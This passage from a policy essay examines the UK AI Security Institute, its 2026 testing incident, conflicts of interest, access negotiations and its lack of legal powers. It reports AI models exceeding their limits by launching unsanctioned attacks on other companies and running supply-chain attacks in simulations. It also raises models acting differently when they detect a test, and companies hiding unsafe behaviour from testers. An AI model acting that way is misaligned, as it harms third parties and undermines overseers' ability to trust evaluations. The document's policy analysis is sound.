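The disclosure reflects better on the institute. It stopped every run within an hour of the alert, warned the people and organisations it could identify, and published its account within about a week. Willison (2026), a software blogger, was already writing on 5 August that the institute had "accidentally attacked other companies". Pinsent Masons, a law firm, noted that the institute's 35-page technical report set out five factors that may have contributed to the incident, including the institute's own decisions about safeguards and internet access. The institute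 also admitted that the margin between failure and success had been narrow in several cases.

Organisations with a reputation to protect are not always this candid. But the institute was investigating itself, a practice its founders had objected to in companies. It planned to bring in METR, an independent evaluator, to review the incident. It also began checking past tests for similar behaviour, so it evidently could not rule out having missed some.

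The institute learned from the incident fairly quickly. In September, before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, it tested whether the model would behave the same way, using other AI models to simulate the whole environment so that nothing could reach the real internet. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that the model made unsanctioned attacks more often than two earlier OpenAI models. It ran supply-chain attacks, which plant malicious code in software that others rely on, in 29.2 per cent of simulations, according to Constantin's *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* (2026). A simulation is safer than an open connection but less realistic, and a model that recognises it as a simulation may act differently. On 1 October the institute published an update on its security changes and remaining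 work.

### Staff from the companies

Many of the people who understand frontier AI have worked for the companies that make it. Leung came from OpenAI, and the institute's chief scientist and research director have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. Such people may share the companies' assumptions about which risks matter, or find it awkward to criticise former colleagues. The institute also hires from the intelligence services and universities, which probably helps.

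Financial conflicts of interest are simpler to deal with. Hogarth, the institute's chair, was an early investor in Anthropic and sold his stake after joining the government. The company was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023 and, as of May 2026, might soon be worth $900 billion, so the sale was, as he told The New York Times, "expensive". It removed his financial reason to favour Anthropic, but it could not change whatever outlook had led him to invest.

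Jobs that officials might take later are harder to deal with. *Advice Letter Rishi Sunak Senior Advisor Anthropic PBC* contains official advice on an Anthropic post for Sunak, who created the institute as prime minister. Clifford, Leung's predecessor as the Prime Minister's adviser, took a global lobbying role at Anthropic while remaining chair of ARIA, a public research funding agency. The chair of the Commons science committee called this "a clear conflict of interest". Neither man tested models for the institute, but a tester who could earn many times more at a company also has a reason to stay on good terms with it. The government could make staff wait before joining a company whose models they had tested, but this would put off some of the people it most needs to hire.

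The institute's findings are some evidence that it isn't lenient with the companies. A report that a model is alarmingly good at hacking is weaker evidence, because it may suit the company that made it. Pinsent Masons reported that some commentators wondered whether the summer's incidents were a stunt to show off the companies' tools. The finding that GPT-6 Astra misbehaved more often than its predecessors is more convincing, since few companies would want to advertise that.

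### The pace of AI progress

Data from the institute now support Leung's worry that institutions respond too slowly to the technology. The institute measures, among other things, the length of cyber task, in human working time, that a model can complete 80 per cent of the time. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026). The length would grow nearly threefold a year at the first rate and nearly sixfold at the second. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than even the faster trend predicted.

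The AI Security Institute's tests are becoming too easy for the newest models. On 1 December 2026 the institute published results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. The institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) says that the network's security design had been reviewed, which made it a more realistic target than the earlier ranges. Kovacs (2026), in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round*, reported that two OpenAI models beat it the first time the institute used it. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, and its fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The model's safeguards were off, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start.

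A test that every strong model passes is still useful for checking a company's claims. If a company said its model could not attack a network like this, 12 successes would refute it. But the test can no longer show where a model's abilities end, or which of two models is more dangerous. The companies also need harder tests, so this limit doesn't by itself put the institute further behind them. The institute can use AI to speed up its own work, as it did when it scanned the records of the July runs and simulated the September test, but it then has to trust the models that help it.

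A government that knew everything the companies know about safety might still not know enough. At the end of November, the institute's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), wrote in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* that AI's capabilities could advance faster than anyone's ability to oversee and control them, while stressing their uncertainty, as The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reported. They also saw no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems.

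## What government expertise can do without legal power

Suppose a company lets the AI Security Institute test a new model before release, and the institute finds that the company's claim about the model's safety is false. The institute can warn ministers or ask the company to fix the fault. If the company refuses, someone needs legal power to make it delay the release.

A government can have expertise, access to models and influence without legal power. The institute knows a good deal about how models behave but much less about how companies make them. It has early access to leading American models as long as the companies and, lately, the American government allow it. It has some influence, though this is hard to measure. Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that it has no legal power to compel a company to share a model, and that changing this would take legislation.

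The institute's founders wanted government to understand AI before regulating it. In 2023 the UK government argued that governments could develop effective AI policy and regulation only if they understood the technology better. That is a good reason to start with expertise, but it doesn't guarantee that regulation will follow.

### The 2023 negotiations over access

TIME gives the fullest account of how the British government got access to the companies' models. In May 2023 Rishi Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in Downing Street and persuaded each of them to let a government taskforce test their latest models before release. About three weeks later he announced that the companies had promised "early or priority access". Officials had negotiated that wording but not the technical details, and a small team in Downing Street was still trying to work out what it meant.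 The companies might hand over their model weights, or put the models on secure government computers where testers could ask about nuclear secrets. Or they might just send testers a link to a model running on company computers, where the companies could watch the tests.

The government asked the companies for their models' weights, which were their most valuable property. The companies refused because they had spent millions of dollars protecting the weights from theft, and giving them to one government would have made it harder to refuse others, including undemocratic ones. Officials soon realised they could run their planned tests through a chat interface. They dropped the request and privately conceded that they should never have made it.

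Some researchers worried that a company that could see the government's tests might adjust its model to hide unsafe behaviour. In the eventual compromise, the companies agreed not to keep logs of the tests or make individual testers identify themselves, and the testers agreed not to enter classified information. The tests still ran on the companies' computers, so the government presumably had to rely largely on their promise not to keep logs.

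The officials were probably right to back down. They had no legal power to demand the weights, and a dispute could have lost them the access they did get. But chat access limits what the institute can learn. Irving told TIME in January 2025 that the institute would ask for weights again, "more intensely", if it needed them. At that point it also lacked the staff and infrastructure to study them. If the companies refused again, he would be no more able to insist than Sunak's officials were.

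### Good relations and secrecy

Officials put good relations first because the institute could not do its job without the companies. The government also wanted to protect an AI economy that TIME valued at £5.8 billion in 2023. Irving said of the need to stay on good terms, "It is hard to avoid that kind of relationship if you're in a purely ..."

Dependence could lead the institute to soften its findings, though its published reports give little sign of that. Dependence can also affect what the institute asks for. Testers who expect a refusal may avoid risking goodwill by requesting training records or another two weeks with the model, and outsiders would not know that they had held back.

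Training records matter even to someone who only wants to test behaviour. If a company has trained its model on material that resembles the tests, the model may pass them and still behave badly elsewhere. The institute will find this harder to spot without those records.

Secrecy further weakens the institute's influence. The institute cannot give companies orders, but it could embarrass them by publishing its results, which it often keeps private. Some of this secrecy is sensible. When its testers got a chatbot to explain how to make anthrax, The New York Times agreed not to name the system. Secrecy about whether a company has fixed a fault is harder to justify, since a fixed fault is much less useful to an attacker.

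The institute is sometimes more open. In October 2026 it published an independent report on the behaviour of Mythos 5 in the July incident, on the same day as Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The model had run without the cyber safeguards Anthropic puts on its generally available models, so the institute had deeper access than an ordinary customer gets. The report is a useful example of openness, but publishing it was fairly easy because the institute had already disclosed the incident in August.

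### Whether findings have changed a release

Defenders of the voluntary approach can reply that it works. Xander Davies, who leads the institute's red team, told The New York Times that companies "actually strengthen their system with us". Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in pre-release tests. The public benefits when companies fix these vulnerabilities, whether or not a law requires them to.

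Voluntary access also came much sooner than a law would have. Sunak got his promise in one meeting. Before the 2024 election, Labour promised "binding regulation" of the most powerful AI developers, but in November 2026 Britain still had no legislative framework for frontier AI, according to *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by MPs on the cross-party Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee. Voluntary access may have made a law seem less urgent, but Parliament seems very unlikely to have passed one in 2023 even without it.

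Getting a company to fix a fault is easier than getting it to delay a product, and the institute's best-known tests don't clearly show that it has caused a delay. TIME's sources said the institute had found no significant new risks in Google's Gemini Ultra, so there was little to act on. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the public, but it announced this before the institute published its findings. The institute may have influenced that decision in private.

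In the more revealing case of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI released the model despite the unsanctioned attacks in the institute's simulations. That doesn't prove that OpenAI ignored the warning, since it may have added safeguards or reasonably judged that behaviour in a simulation did not justify holding the model back. But the decision to release was OpenAI's, and the British government could not have overruled it.

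The committee's report also says that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee "action when public and company safety assessments differ". In January 2025 the institute was working on capability thresholds, levels of ability that would indicate severe risk and could trigger stricter regulation. With such thresholds, everyone would at least know in advance what counts as too dangerous. But the government would also need the power to stop the release of a model that crossed one. The committee listed both risk thresholds and the power to halt deployment among ten gaps in Britain's framework.

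### American power over releases

The American government has far more power over the same companies. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). The models became available again on 1 July. A June executive order had called for a voluntary framework for early government access and disclaimed any licensing requirement, but Lawfare described the result as a licensing system in practice.

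*White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the government had blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national. This is probably the same order. If so, it shows how crude export controls are for this purpose. They govern who may receive a technology, and a company with very many users can't easily check everyone's nationality, so it may have to withdraw the product altogether. An official can also impose such a control without testing the model or explaining what would make it safe enough.

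Leung's 2019 thesis predicted that the state would turn to export controls, and that its authority over AI would grow as its relative understanding shrank. The first prediction has held up well. The second is harder to judge, because the United States has intelligence agencies and its own testing centre, so June was not a clear case of power without expertise. But June does show that officials need expertise to make use of the time they gain by withdrawing a model, because someone has to work out what to test in that time and when to let the model back.

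The administration went further over the summer. CNBC's report *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) said in July that officials were deciding which companies and organisations could use the newest models, a choice Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made themselves. The administration had also asked OpenAI to restrict the release of GPT-5.6. A White House official denied that the administration approves releases.

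In September this power affected the British institute. Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, reported that Anthropic had withheld Mythos 5.1 from the institute, the first time the company had left it out of testing before a release. Later that month Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the institute until American agencies had tested them. A senior official told the publication that the policy applied "because they're American companies". Stan reports that the administration wanted to secure American systems before the companies shared the models with partners.

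This was only a request, but the companies had good reason to comply because the government making it had taken two models off the market three months earlier. Britain had no similar record when it asked for model weights in 2023.

The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the administration had reversed its position, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri say that access returned after 17 days, which is the time between the two newspaper reports. Anthropic had already withheld Mythos 5.1 by 9 September, so in its case the interruption probably lasted at least a month. The institute had not caused the interruption and had no legal means of ending it.

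### The 2026 debate on legal powers

Ministers had for some time avoided the question of whether to give the AI Security Institute legal powers. The Tony Blair Institute's undated paper *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* describes press reports of a planned bill that would make the companies' voluntary commitments binding and turn the AI Security Institute into an arm's-length body. When an MP asked in July 2025 whether the institute would get statutory powers, the minister replied that existing regulators were best placed to regulate most AI systems at the point of use (Clark, 2025, *AI Security Institute*). A minister in the Lords gave a similar answer that October.

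That reply is reasonable for a tool that screens job applications, but frontier models have too many uses for any one regulator to cover. The Tony Blair Institute also warned that many existing regulators lack the resources, powers and technical expertise to deal with AI.

The summer's incidents made ministers a little more open to legislation. On 4 September, in a letter published by the House of Commons, the chair of the science committee asked the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient. Narayan told Reuters that the government would consider regulation to force testing before release if necessary, according to IT Pro's *Reports*. He also described Britain's early access as "really, really unique" and shared only with the United States.

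By October, Taylor (2026) was asking in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, an article for The House magazine, whether the institute was still fit for purpose. Taylor wrote that it kept Britain in touch with America and China as they developed more powerful agents, but was treading a "delicate path" as calls for regulation grew louder. In November the MPs' committee took a firmer position, arguing that decisions about acceptable risk must ultimately rest with a government accountable to Parliament. It included statutory access to models among the missing powers.

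The institute's directors wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, on 29 November. He read parts of the letter to a parliamentary committee the next day, and the chair of the committee behind the November report published a transcript (Byrne (2026), in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*). In those passages de Zoete and Burnikell warned that AI companies were using AI to build their next models, which seemed to be speeding up development, though they were very unsure how far this would go.

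This warning is relevant to what powers a government would need. A test just before release may come too late if the danger arises while a company is using the model internally to build the next one. The committee had listed weak controls on internal use and training as a separate gap. A law that guaranteed only the kind of access the institute already has would not close that gap.

Burnham responded with four principles for international agreement, covering human control, transparency, independent verification and the use of AI for good. He suggested that independent experts might work inside the AI labs, which could give them the knowledge of training that the institute lacks. When Byrne asked whether the companies would accept these proposals, Burnham said some people in the industry had told him governments needed to intervene. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office,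 2026) also announced a Cabinet committee on AI, offered companies the institute's help with evaluation and asked them to be transparent, but it announced no legal powers for the institute.

Legal powers would help less than their supporters might hope. The committee acknowledged that most developers of the most advanced models are headquartered in America or China, outside British jurisdiction. Britain could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain. But if such a law had been in force in September, Anthropic would have faced a British demand that contradicted an American request, and it would probably have followed the American request. The law could then have kept an untested model out of Britain, which has some value, but the institute would have learned nothing about the model. Britain also could not recall an open-weight model after its developer had published it.

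Legal powers might also make companies less forthcoming. A company that shares a model voluntarily may offer extras, such as a version without safeguards, while one that is compelled to share may hand over only what the law specifies. Parliament could reduce this problem by giving the powers to ministers or a separate regulator and leaving the institute to test and advise. Companies would probably still be somewhat more guarded than they are now, because a bad test result could lead to an order. That drawback seems acceptable in exchange for the power to stop a release in a serious case.

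David Krueger, a computer scientist who spent six months helping to set up the institute and left in early 2024, has a more basic objection. Mattila reports in *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab* that Krueger considers many of the methods inadequate to the danger and has called them "silly" and "BS". He wants international limits on AI capabilities, enforced mostly by America and China, and thinks the most robust approach would be to stop making advanced AI chips. He would not be satisfied if the institute gained statutory powers, because he doubts that its kind of testing is adequate or that Britain is the country that most needs to act.

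Leung's position on legal powers is less clear, as neither TIME nor The New York Times quotes her on whether the institute should be able to compel access or block a release. The evaluations she and Ilott proposed as a guide to intervention are of limited use to a government that cannot intervene. The institute also does not meet her standard of a public-interest body that makes the decisions, because it can advise a company against releasing a model but the company decides.
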